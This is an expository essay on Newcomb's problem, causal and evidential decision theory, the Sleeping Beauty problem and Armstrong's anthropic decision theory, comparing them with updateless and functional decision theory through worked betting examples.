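# Anthropic decision theory and causal decision theory on Newcomb-style problems

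## Newcomb's problem and the puzzles about copies

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a theory of rational choice for agents who may have exact copies of themselves, or who may face the same decision twice without remembering the first time. Stuart Armstrong set it out in 2011 and revised it in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). An agent who follows ADT chooses as if she controlled her copies' decisions along with her own. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT), which philosophers developed in the 1970s, judges an act by its expected effects. An agent's choice does not cause her copy's choice, even if the two are certain to match, so the theories can lead to different choices. Such matches also occur without copies, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem, which philosophers had debated for about forty years before ADT appeared.

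### Two boxes and a predictor

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this, and she knows that nobody will touch the boxes again before she chooses.

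| | The million is in the closed box | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Californian physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party through their friend David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which set off what one journal called "Newcombmania". Both boxes were opaque in the essay, according to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Later versions make one box clear for convenience, which doesn't change the problem. Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves out the million if he foresees a random choice, so a player who plans to flip a coin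 doesn't get it.

The puzzle reached a much larger audience in July 1973, when Martin Gardner devoted his *Scientific American* column to it. Nozick went through the readers' letters, and Gardner printed Nozick's comments in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 correspondents, 89 would take only the closed box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent, and five suggested ways to cheat. The split shows that neither answer is a slip that people correct once someone points it out, though it doesn't settle which one is right.

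### The evidential sum and the causal sum

Decision theorists usually rank acts by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The difficulty is deciding which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good one would expect the world to be, given that one does it. So its formula uses the probability of each state S conditional on the act A:

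V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here u is the value of the outcome, and the sum runs over all the states. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, in the sense that whichever choice the player makes, there is a 99% probability that he forecast it. Treat dollars as the measure of value. Then:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

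The expected payoff from one-boxing is ninety times that from two-boxing, and it would still be higher if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin toss. If his accuracy is p, the two expected payoffs are equal when 1,000,000p = 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, which gives p = 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers worked out the same figure and saw no further problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis stated the condition more generally. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing is better whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

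The predictor's "accuracy" in the sum is the probability that he predicted one box given that the chooser takes one. A track record might instead show how often people took one box given that he had predicted it, and the two numbers can differ. Schmidtz and Wright credit this point to Isaac Levi. The standard version of the problem stipulates the probability used in the sum.

CDT uses a different probability. Lewis also supplied the best-known version of its formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside several others:

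U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Two of these matter in Newcomb's problem. In the first, the million is in the box whatever she does, and in the second, the box is empty whatever she does. If the first has probability q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

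The causal theorist can prefer taking both boxes without hoping to outwit the predictor. If she is nearly sure that she will take both, and trusts a 99% predictor, her q is about 0.01. She then values taking both boxes at $11,000 and taking one at $10,000. For a player who is nearly sure that she will take one box, q is about 0.99, and the values are $991,000 for both boxes and $990,000 for one. Both players can see that the second is in a far better position, but the causal theorist denies that taking one box is a way to get into that position.

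Robert Stalnaker had reached the same verdict earlier, in a 1972 letter to Lewis that proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would be the case". The predictor makes his forecast before the agent acts, and her act cannot change it, so "if I were to take one box, he would have predicted one box" is exactly as probable as the statement that he predicted one box. The causal formulas can give different answers in odd cases, but they agree on Newcomb's problem.

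### The dominance argument

The case for two-boxing doesn't depend on q. In the table, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" because it is better in every state. Nozick sharpened the argument by imagining that the closed box is transparent on its far side and that someone has been staring into it for a week. Whatever that person sees, he knows that the player will leave with $1,000 more if she takes both.

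Both camps accept, though, that dominance reasoning needs a restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. Her reasoning fails because studying changes her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, and the two camps disagree about what kind of independence it requires.

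An evidential theorist accepts a dominance argument only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that the act does not change the probability she assigns to each state. In Newcomb's problem it does, so she rejects the argument. She may prefer to redraw the table with the columns "he predicted correctly" and "he predicted incorrectly", whose probabilities are the same whichever act she picks. Neither act dominates in that table. A causal theorist requires only that the act not influence the state. She finds the redrawn table misleading because, once the box is full or empty, the player's choice determines whether the prediction is correct.

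Nozick had tried the evidential restriction and given it up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene that causes both a tendency towards scholarly behaviour and a painful disease that kills its victims in their thirties. T had neither. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic rather than a baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because an academic career would be evidence that S was his father. The man's choice of career can't change who his father was.

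I find the example persuasive about the father. It carries over to the boxes only if the two cases are alike in the respect that matters, and Nozick warned that a parallel case cannot settle the harder one unless we can also explain why the harder one seems less clear. An evidential theorist can also agree with Nozick about the career. The man already knows which life he prefers, so if the gene works through his preferences, he has that evidence before he chooses, and his choice adds nothing to it. Ellery Eells extended this argument, claiming that EDT also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem when applied by someone who reflects on her own beliefs and desires. Most writers don't accept this and treat EDT as recommending one-boxing. The calculations above do too, because they use the conditional probabilities as the story states them.

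### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

One-boxers argue informally that most people who take one box go home with a million, while most who take two go home with a thousand. If rational choice is about getting what you want, they conclude, something must be wrong with a theory whose followers predictably get so little of it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a careful version from Christopher Meacham, who holds that if we expect people who use one theory to be generally richer than people who use another, that is a prima facie reason to favour the first.

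Lewis, a two-boxer, took this as a taunt and replied that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich. The million wasn't there when they chose, he argued, because the predictor had reserved it for people he expected to be irrational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already concluded that anyone good enough at predicting behaviour can arrange for irrational people to prosper.

Surprisingly, Lewis did not think this reply should move a one-boxer. He had hoped everyone could agree that a good predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. But suppose the predictor announces that he will now leave the million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational by the *evidential* standard. As soon as the player believes him, that choice is excellent news about the million, so it is rational by the evidential standard, and the story contradicts itself. An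 evidential theorist can therefore go on denying that foreseeable riches ever go to the irrational, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* takes the exchange further in a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Their predictor is 90% reliable, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Chloe brings up an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica saw that the million was missing. Their friend Fred saw the million in his box and took only that box, gaining nothing by leaving the other $1,000. Both women think Fred was foolish, but he ended up richer than Erica, so Chloe concludes that riches aren't always a sign of rationality. Erica answers that she and Fred had different evidence and so faced different choices, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

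Chloe's better reply is that a fair comparison gives both players the same boxes. Over many rounds, Erica will find a full box 90% of the time and Chloe only 10% of the time. With Erica's boxes, one-boxing averages $900,000 a round and two-boxing averages $901,000. With Chloe's boxes, the averages are $100,000 and $101,000. Given the same boxes, the two-boxer always gets $1,000 more. Erica can reply that the contents of a person's boxes correlate with how she chooses, and that holding the boxes constant removes the correlation that makes one-boxers rich.

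Greene thinks the two sides are running different experiments. If we vary the *act* and keep everything it doesn't influence the same, two-boxing does better. If we vary the player's *decision theory* and let the predictor respond to it, the one-boxing theory does better. This happens by ordinary causation, since the player's theory is one of the things the predictor detects. That seems to me the most useful way to put it, although it doesn't settle which experiment measures rationality. A causal theorist can accept both results. She can advise people to become one-boxers before the predictor looks at them, and still hold that anyone already facing the boxes should take both.

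### Sleeping Beauty

The puzzles that ADT was built for start from a question about belief. The best known is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the whole plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

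Armstrong's "incubator" variant, taken from Nick Bostrom, involves no drug. Nobody exists at the start. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Someone who finds herself in such a room has to ask how the coin landed. Problems like these are called anthropic because the agent does not know which observer she is, or how many observers like her there are.

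One answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she was going to wake up, so waking tells her nothing new, and she should keep the credence she had in a fair coin. The general principle behind this is the self-sampling assumption. An observer gives each world its non-anthropic probability, the one someone outside it would assign, and then treats herself as a random pick from the observers who exist in that world and belong to the relevant group, her "reference class". The 1/2 for heads all goes to Monday, and the 1/2 for tails splits evenly into 1/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday. So Beauty's credence that it is Monday is 3/4.

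The other answer, 1/3, follows from the self-indication assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers you might be. There are three: Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails. Each belongs to a world with a non-anthropic probability of 1/2, so they get equal weights, which must add up to 1. Only one of the three is a heads waking, so the probability of heads is 1/3. The same arithmetic applies to the incubator, with rooms in place of days.

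Elga reached 1/3 without the general principle. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly alike to her, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers don't need the result before Monday night and could toss the coin then, and her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads should be 1/2. Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are therefore equally likely before she learns either fact, at 1/3 each. The second step is a problem for a halfer who starts from the credences given two paragraphs earlier, because when she learns that it is Monday, ordinary updating raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet.

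Thirders also have to explain an awkward shift in Beauty's credence. On Sunday, she gives heads 1/2 and is certain that by Monday she will give it 1/3, although she will have learned nothing in the meantime that rules out any possible world. Elga accepted this and took it to be a lesson of the case. Counting frequencies doesn't settle whether her credence on Monday should be 1/2 or 1/3, because the concept of frequency doesn't determine whether to count runs or wakings. Over 1,000 runs of the experiment, there will be about 500 heads wakings and 1,000 tails wakings, so about a third of the wakings follow heads, while about half of the runs are heads runs.

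### Why a credence does not settle a choice

Even after Beauty settles on 1/2 or 1/3 as the probability of heads, she may not know what to do. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays out if the coin landed tails, and all her gains and losses go into one bank account. If the coin landed tails, she will get this offer twice, in the same state of mind, and will almost certainly answer the same way both times. Should she treat her choice as a decision about one ticket or two?

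On CDT she counts only the ticket she is deciding about now, because her answer today has no influence on her answer on the other day. On EDT she counts both, because buying now is excellent evidence that she also buys on the other day. A halfer who counts both tickets weighs tails against heads two to one, because she gives each a probability of 1/2 but has two tickets on tails and one on heads. A thirder who counts only her own ticket gets the same ratio, because she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and heads 1/3, with one ticket on each. The ratio is one to one for a halfer who counts a single ticket and four to one for a thirder who counts both.

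So anyone watching Beauty bet at two to one can't tell whether she is a halfer using EDT or a thirder using CDT. Armstrong makes this point in general terms, and it is his reason for leaving anthropic probabilities out of his theory and working directly with decisions. Even if halfers and thirders settled their argument, Beauty would still have to decide whether to count what her other self will do.

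The player in front of the boxes has a question of the same form. She doesn't cause the forecast, but it will very probably match her choice, and she has to decide whether to count the match. It isn't obvious that the two questions must have the same answer. Beauty's other waking is the same person going through the same deliberation, while a predictor might have only a brain scan and a good record. The open question is whether there is a good reason to count copies and ignore forecasts, or whether a single answer fits both kinds of problem.

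## How anthropic decision theory works and what it claims to cover

Armstrong argues that Beauty should count her other self's choice if the two choices are linked. Her decision therefore depends on what makes choices linked, which he defined differently in 2011 and 2017. The two definitions lead to much the same behaviour in the anthropic puzzles, but they imply different points of disagreement between causal theorists and ADT.

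### Links and coincidences

Two people can be certain to act alike even though their decisions are unrelated. Armstrong's example in the 2011 version is a twenty-pound note that Beauty, her copy and a stranger would each pick up if they came across it. If Beauty were to leave the note, her copy would leave it too, but the stranger would still take it. Armstrong calls the match with the copy a link and the match with the stranger a coincidence.

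The test relies on a claim about what would happen if Beauty acted differently, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about such claims. A causal theorist can say that Beauty can't affect the copy, who is in another room and would pick up the note anyway.

To avoid the dispute, Armstrong describes the agents as computer programs. Two identical deterministic programs give the same output for the same input, whatever one thinks about causes. He imagines a program A that knows its own code, which is possible because a program can contain a full description of itself. Part of that code, which he calls module M, makes A assume that any agent running an identical program will give the same output on the same input, and decide on that basis. This assumption is true of identical programs, so module M gives the agent no false beliefs.

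Both programs need the module. Suppose A and B are the same except that only A has it. A may conclude that B would reach the same decision, but only by overlooking this difference. Once A acts on that conclusion, it may do something that B would not. Under the 2011 definition, two agents' decisions are linked if both can prove that they will make the same decision. To avoid this problem, the definition also requires the proof to hold after the agents take into account that they know about the link.

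Armstrong calls this definition informal, and read literally, it seems to count some coincidences as linked decisions. Beauty and the stranger might both be able to prove that they will each pick up a £20 note, though knowing this would not change either one's decision. Treating their decisions as linked does no harm here, since taking the money is best either way, but the case suggests that provable agreement is not quite what the example was meant to illustrate.

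Causal theorists raise a similar difficulty. Armstrong says that identical causal theorists will generally not be linked, while identical evidential theorists will be. Yet two identical causal agents can surely prove that they will choose alike, and the proof still holds once they know it, since neither would change her choice because of a match she can't influence. Presumably Armstrong means that linked agents must also use the match in deciding. If so, whether two agents are linked depends partly on which decision theory they follow, and not only on how similar their minds are.

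### The rule

An agent who follows the 2011 version of ADT begins by finding all the decisions linked with her own. She then picks the option with the highest expected utility, acting as if she controlled all of those decisions at once and using the objective probabilities of the possible worlds. Armstrong gives the rule in words. In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, it would be:

V(d) = Σ P(w) × u(w, d)

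Here w is a possible world, P(w) is its objective probability, and u(w, d) is the value of that world to the agent if every linked agent in it chooses d. The formula has the same form as the causal one, except that d stands for a choice made by every linked agent, while A in the causal formula stands for one act by one person.

"Objective" here means non-anthropic. The agent starts with prior probabilities, such as 1/2 for each side of a fair coin, and uses Bayes' theorem to update them on what she observes. Beauty would update on a reliable note saying the coin had landed heads, for example. But she doesn't adjust for how many observers might be having her experience, so without such evidence heads and tails stay at 1/2 each. Unlike a halfer, she doesn't need to split the tails probability between Monday and Tuesday, because she is choosing for both days together.

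ADT still has something like a reference class. The self-sampling assumption requires specifying a reference class before calculating anything, and different classes give very different answers. Under ADT, the class is the set of decisions that the agent can prove are linked to hers. Armstrong considers it an advantage that the theory's definition determines this set. The set may leave out the decisions of agents who look very similar to her. If one ADT agent is selfish and another cares about everybody, their aims differ too much for them to prove they will choose alike, so neither should decide as if choosing for both.

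### Agents who are not quite alike

Module M works only for identical programs. To go beyond that case, Armstrong changes Sleeping Beauty to include two types of agent, both of whom want to raise as much money as possible for the same cause. One type is indifferent to trading. The other dislikes it and suffers a penalty worth 5p if she buys anything, which the first type doesn't care about. If the coin lands tails, there is one agent of each type, and if it lands heads, there is only one agent, who is equally likely to be of either type. Each agent can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

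Suppose the coupon costs 60p. An agent who considers only her own purchase counts a 60p loss on heads and a 40p gain on tails. The expected value is 0.5 × (−0.60 + 0.40) = −£0.10 for the indifferent agent and −£0.15 for the reluctant one, so both refuse. If they treat their decisions as linked, the gain on tails counts twice, because both of them buy. The indifferent agent then expects 0.5 × (−0.60 + 2 × 0.40) = £0.10, and the reluctant one expects £0.05 after her penalty. Both buy, so the assumption that they would choose alike is correct.

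When the coupon costs 66p, the same assumption fails. The indifferent agent calculates 0.5 × (−0.66 + 2 × 0.34) = £0.01 and buys, while the reluctant one gets −£0.04 and refuses. The table gives these figures and those for a 70p coupon.

| Price | Indifferent agent, assuming a link | Reluctant agent, assuming a link | Do they choose alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.60 | +£0.10, buys | +£0.05, buys | Yes |
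| £0.66 | +£0.01, buys | −£0.04, refuses | No |
| £0.70 | −£0.05, refuses | −£0.10, refuses | Yes |

Armstrong's more general module N deals with all of these cases. An agent with module N considers the hypothesis that her decision is linked with another agent's, and works out what each of them would do if both accepted it. She accepts the hypothesis if they would then decide alike and the other agent also has module N. Otherwise she rejects it. At 60p both agents accept the link and buy, and at 70p both accept it and refuse. At 66p both reject the link, because if they accepted it, only the indifferent agent would buy. Each then considers her own purchase alone and refuses, so their choices match without being linked. On these figures, the agents reject the link at prices between about 63p and 67p, where only the indifferent agent would want a joint purchase.

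Module N also resolves the case of the stranger and the banknote. The stranger will pick up the money, but he doesn't have module N, so Beauty has no reason to choose on his behalf.

One disputable step in the example is that both agents still give tails a probability of 1/2 after learning which type they are. Armstrong's reason is that any given Beauty is as likely to be the indifferent agent after tails, when she is one of two, as after heads, when the single agent could be either type. But an outsider who learned only that an indifferent agent exists would raise the probability of tails to 2/3, because such an agent is certain to exist after tails and has only an even chance of existing after heads. At that probability, agents who ignored the link would buy at 60p anyway, expecting gains of about 7p and 2p, so the link would make no difference.

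So the calculations seem to rely on some anthropic reasoning after all. The verdicts for linked agents are better supported, because judging the joint purchase before the coin toss gives the same results. At 60p, buying is worth 10p to the cause and costs the reluctant agent an expected 3.75p, since there is a one-in-four chance that she will never exist. At 66p, it is worth only 1p to the cause and costs her the same. She would still agree to buy at 60p and refuse at 66p.

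### The three principles of 2017

In the 2017 version, Armstrong derives the recommended behaviour from three principles about anthropic situations.

*Anthropic diachronic consistency* means that an agent can commit her future self to an action if her present and future selves have the same preferences. Suppose that Beauty wants her total winnings to be as large as possible. If she buys a coupon every time she wakes, she will pay for one coupon if the coin lands heads, or pay for two and collect two payouts if it lands tails. On Sunday she therefore plans to buy whenever the price is below two-thirds of a pound. Her preferences are the same when she wakes, so she sticks to the plan.

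The people in Armstrong's incubator can't make a plan on Sunday, because they don't exist until after the coin toss. Under the principle of *irrelevant outside details*, something outside the experiment shouldn't change the agents' choice if it makes no difference to what they care about. An earlier life spent waiting for the experiment to begin would be such a detail, so the newly created agents should choose as they would if they had existed beforehand and been able to plan.

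*Irrelevant inside details* is about the experiment itself. If two situations have the same set-up and offer the same linked options, and each option is worth the same to the agents in both, then the agents should choose alike in both. In 2011 Armstrong called an axiom to this effect "isomorphic decisions". He needed it for selfish agents because consistency over time doesn't determine what they should choose. A selfish copy cares only about what happens to her, and nobody who plans before the copies exist has quite that interest.

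Armstrong also replaced the idea of provable agreement with that of a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on two agents' joint choices that comes true if both of them believe it. The coupon agents have four possible combinations of choices, and the restriction "we will choose alike" rules out two of them. This restriction is self-confirming at 60p, because both agents buy if they believe it, but not at 66p, because believing it leads one to buy and the other to refuse. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises expected utility given the linking, still using non-anthropic probabilities.

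Armstrong points out that CDT itself amounts to accepting one such linking. Suppose that at 60p each coupon agent treats the other's choice as settled independently of her own. Both refuse to buy, and nothing that happens afterwards gives either of them a reason to think she was wrong. Causal agents, then, can also rely on an assumption that they make true themselves, which answers the complaint that ADT agents do so. It also follows that being self-confirming isn't enough to make an assumption the right one to adopt. At 60p both the causal agents' assumption and the ADT agents' assumption are self-confirming, and by her own figures each agent does better under the one that leads them to buy.

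This account of the disagreement seems clearer to me than the 2011 one, in which Armstrong had to say that identical causal theorists aren't linked, although they are bound to choose alike. In the newer account, the restriction "we will choose alike" is also available to causal theorists, but they decline to base their decision on it.

### What a causal theorist can accept

ADT is non-causal in a limited sense. Under its rule, an agent evaluates her options as if she controlled decisions that she knows she doesn't cause, such as those of her copies. The copies' decisions match hers because they all began alike and are working through the same problem.

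Causal theorists can accept that agents should sometimes commit their future selves. They already agree that agents benefit from becoming one-boxers before the predictor examines them, and *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) makes the same point about resolutions that people cannot break. The same point applies to Beauty on Sunday, since her plan causes what she does each time she wakes.

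Yudkowsky contrasts this with a case in which a gene makes people both fond of chewing gum and likely to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum offers a little protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. A causal theorist approves of a commitment only for what it causes, and resolving early in life not to chew gum wouldn't remove the gene, so she has no reason to do it.

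She may be less willing to accept that she should act as though she had made a commitment she never made. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) criticize CDT because its followers would give it up for future Newcomb problems but not for any already under way. They report that some of CDT's defenders, including the philosopher James Joyce, accept this inconsistency as rational. This may not matter much in Beauty's case, since a causal theorist who is a thirder already bets at the two-to-one odds that Sunday's plan requires.

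She also has no reason to let an earlier event influence her if it affects neither what she wants nor what she can now bring about.

An agent can reject Armstrong's principle of irrelevant inside details, and the coupon priced at 60p shows why. In one version of the experiment with duplicates, each copy cares only about her own money, while in another, each cares about the average across all existing copies. If the coin lands tails and both copies buy, each gains 40p, so the average gain is also 40p. If it lands heads, the only buyer loses 60p, so the average loss is also 60p. If everyone refuses, nothing changes. Each linked option is therefore worth the same in both versions, so the principle requires the selfish copies to choose as the others do.

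But if only one of the two copies buys after tails, a selfish buyer still gains 40p for herself, while the average rises by just 20p. Under Armstrong's principle, this difference is irrelevant because one copy buying alone is not a linked option. It is highly relevant to the causal theorist, who asks what her own purchase adds with the other copy's choice held fixed. Her purchase adds twice as much if she is selfish as it does if she values the average. She would accept the principle if she agreed with ADT that agents choose between linked options, but she does not.

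### Updateless and functional decision theory

Armstrong presents ADT as part of a larger family of decision theories. The oldest member that bears directly on his work is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai treats an agent as a program that takes her memories and perceptions as input and returns a decision, and the world as a larger program that may run the agent's program at several points. The agent considers what would follow from each output her program could return for her current input. She includes the effects everywhere that program runs, and everywhere a different program runs that must logically give the same output.

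The theory is "updateless" because the agent does not use her input to revise the probabilities of the possible worlds. She can still ignore the worlds in which her answer to that input makes no difference, so in ordinary cases she makes the same choice as if she had updated. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy has the highest expected utility according to her prior beliefs. A policy specifies what to do for every possible observation.

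Dai's first version evaluated one action at a time, and the entry gives an example where this can go wrong. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but she gets nothing if her choice differs from the one a simulation predicts she would have made had the coin landed the other way. If she has the wrong expectation about that other choice, she may settle for $10. An agent who picks a whole policy will choose $20 for both results. An ADT agent similarly chooses for all the linked decisions together, rather than guessing what the other agents will do and responding to that.

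Functional decision theory (FDT) came later and is closer in form to CDT. A causal theorist imagines changing her act and whatever it causes, while an agent who follows FDT imagines changing the output of her decision procedure and everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this broader relation "subjunctive dependence" and explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will almost certainly show 7336 too, because both are working out the same sum. But if both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one instead wouldn't have changed the other's colour. Armstrong drew the same distinction with his examples of the copy and the stranger.

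FDT differs from ADT in two ways that matter for cases without copies. First, an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure counts under FDT, just as a second instance of it does, so the theory covers a predictor who has such a model. Second, the match doesn't have to be perfect. For example, the chance that a calculator might malfunction weakens the dependence without removing it. Armstrong's 2011 definition of ADT requires proof that two decisions are linked, though he says it would be more useful in practice to speak of the *probability* that they are. He expects that ADT could handle this like any other uncertainty, but he leaves the job for another occasion.

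FDT has a problem that Armstrong was trying to avoid. A procedure's output is a matter of logic, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. With module N, the agent instead asks what would happen if both agents accepted a hypothesis about each other.

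*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sorts theories by whether the agent calculates by evidence, by causes or by the output of her procedure, and by whether she first updates on her observations. These two dimensions are independent, since an agent following an updateless version of CDT still defects against a psychological twin. ADT isn't among the six resulting theories, but it can be placed roughly. It is closest to the functional theories in counting every linked decision. The 2011 version falls between the updating and updateless theories, because the agent updates normally on ordinary evidence but makes no allowance for the number of observers.

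### The scope that Armstrong claims

In the 2011 version, Armstrong applies ADT to several older anthropic puzzles, including Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". In this puzzle, physics leaves open whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts the self-indication assumption declares, before any experiment, that the larger universe is a trillion times more likely. An ADT agent can decide how to bet without this probability. A selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, because even in the larger universe he can collect only his own winnings. If he cares about the total winnings of everyone who reasons as he does, he will accept odds of a trillion to one, since a correct bet on the larger universe pays off for a trillion times as many people. In *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong recasts several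 such paradoxes as decisions and argues that they then feel much less counter-intuitive.

The 2017 paper keeps classical decision theory for situations that are not anthropic. That seems to leave out Newcomb's problem in its usual form, since the player knows exactly who she is and nobody has copied her. The 2011 version covers slightly more because it counts precommitments as decisions, so ADT agents can do well in problems about promises.

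Armstrong also says in the 2017 paper that ADT is just the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, which are far more general. His post *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* describes it as basically a piece of UDT that he can justify with fewer and more natural assumptions than UDT needs. This helps when defending ADT to someone who doubts the larger theories, because she can accept its conclusions about Beauty without accepting anything else. But the two statements about ADT's scope are hard to reconcile. If ADT is right about copies because UDT is right in general, there seems to be little reason to return to classical decision theory when there are no copies.

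Armstrong describes the theory as practical rather than normative, which eases the tension somewhat. On this reading, he has to offer a workable way to act in anthropic situations, but he doesn't have to show that anyone who acts differently is irrational. In the abstract he claims more, promising to resolve how agents "ought to act" and to find the correct decision.

A reader who was drafting an account of UDT replied to Armstrong's post by dividing decision problems into levels. The reader placed Armstrong's work on the simplest level, where the agent is uncertain only about which of several known positions she occupies. Newcomb's problem is one level up, because the agent must first work out where in the world her copies are.

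## Betting in Sleeping Beauty

On simple bets about the coin, ADT and CDT agree more often than their definitions suggest. The usual way to compare them is by the highest price Beauty should pay, each time she wakes, for a coupon worth £1 if the coin lands tails. That price depends on both her decision theory and what she wants the money for.

### What the coupon is worth to an ADT agent

Let the coupon cost £x, and suppose that Beauty gives everything she wins to a cause. With one purchase on heads and two on tails, buying is worth

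½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive for any price below £2/3, as Beauty had worked out on Sunday. The limit is the same if she cares about the total welfare of her copies, since two gains count twice in a total.

If Beauty cares about the average welfare of her copies, two copies gaining £(1 − x) each are no better than one copy gaining that amount. Buying then has an expected value of ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, so she pays at most £1/2. Caring about the average makes obvious sense in the incubator, where the copies are separate people. For the ordinary Beauty, Armstrong imagines that she takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it at once and cares only about the pleasure she will remember a week later. After tails, the drug leaves her with only one such memory, however many times she ate.

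The most Beauty will pay also depends on whose welfare she includes in the average. Armstrong points out that including a large outside population moves this amount back towards the higher price, because adding one person to a large group barely reduces anyone's share. With n outsiders, she will pay up to (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n) pounds, which is 50p with no outsiders, about 65p with ten, and close to 67p with a great many.

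A selfish Beauty is harder to advise. In 2011 Armstrong used his principle about irrelevant inside details to set her limit at £1/2. In 2017 he distinguished two kinds of selfishness, one with a limit of £1/2 and the other with a limit of £2/3. Both limits follow from asking what a selfish person would have wanted before the incubator tossed its coin. If she thinks of herself as whoever is created, she is sure to exist. She loses £x on heads and gains £(1 − x) on tails, so her limit is £1/2. If she instead thinks of herself as one particular person of the two the incubator could create, she has only an even chance of existing on heads. She therefore buys a losing coupon with probability 1/4 and a winning one with probability 1/2. Buying is worth ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x), which is positive for prices below £2/3.

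### The causal and evidential prices

A causal theorist holds her choice at the other waking fixed and counts only the coupon she is being offered. A thirder serving a cause values that purchase at ⅓(−x) + ⅔(1 − x) = ⅔ − x, so she pays up to £2/3. A halfer values it at ½ − x and pays up to £1/2. Selfish causal agents pay the same prices because they also count only one purchase.

If she cares about the average, she counts only half of her own gain from buying after tails. The thirder's expected value becomes ⅓(−x) + ⅔ × ½(1 − x), so she will pay at most £1/2. The halfer's becomes ½(−x) + ½ × ½(1 − x), so her limit falls to £1/3.

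An evidential decision theorist counts the coupons from both days. If she serves a cause, her expected gain as a halfer is the same as the ADT agent's. Her expected gain as a thirder is ⅓(−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x), which is positive when x is below £4/5.

| What Beauty cares about | ADT | CDT, thirder | CDT, halfer | EDT, halfer | EDT, thirder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cause, or her copies' total welfare | £2/3 | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £4/5 |
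| Her copies' average welfare | £1/2 | £1/2 | £1/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Only herself | £1/2 or £2/3 | £2/3 | £1/2 | £1/2 | £2/3 |

The 80p limit is too high. At 75p, the evidential thirder expects the cause to gain about 8p, but she could have worked out on Sunday that always buying at that price loses an average of 12.5p per experiment. She counts the extra waking twice, first by doubling the weight she gives to tails and then by doubling the payoff she expects after tails. The causal thirder counts it only in her credence, and the evidential halfer counts it only in the payoff.

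The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both match ADT when Beauty serves a cause or values her copies' average welfare. When she is selfish, the causal thirder matches ADT under one definition of the self, and the evidential halfer matches it under the other.

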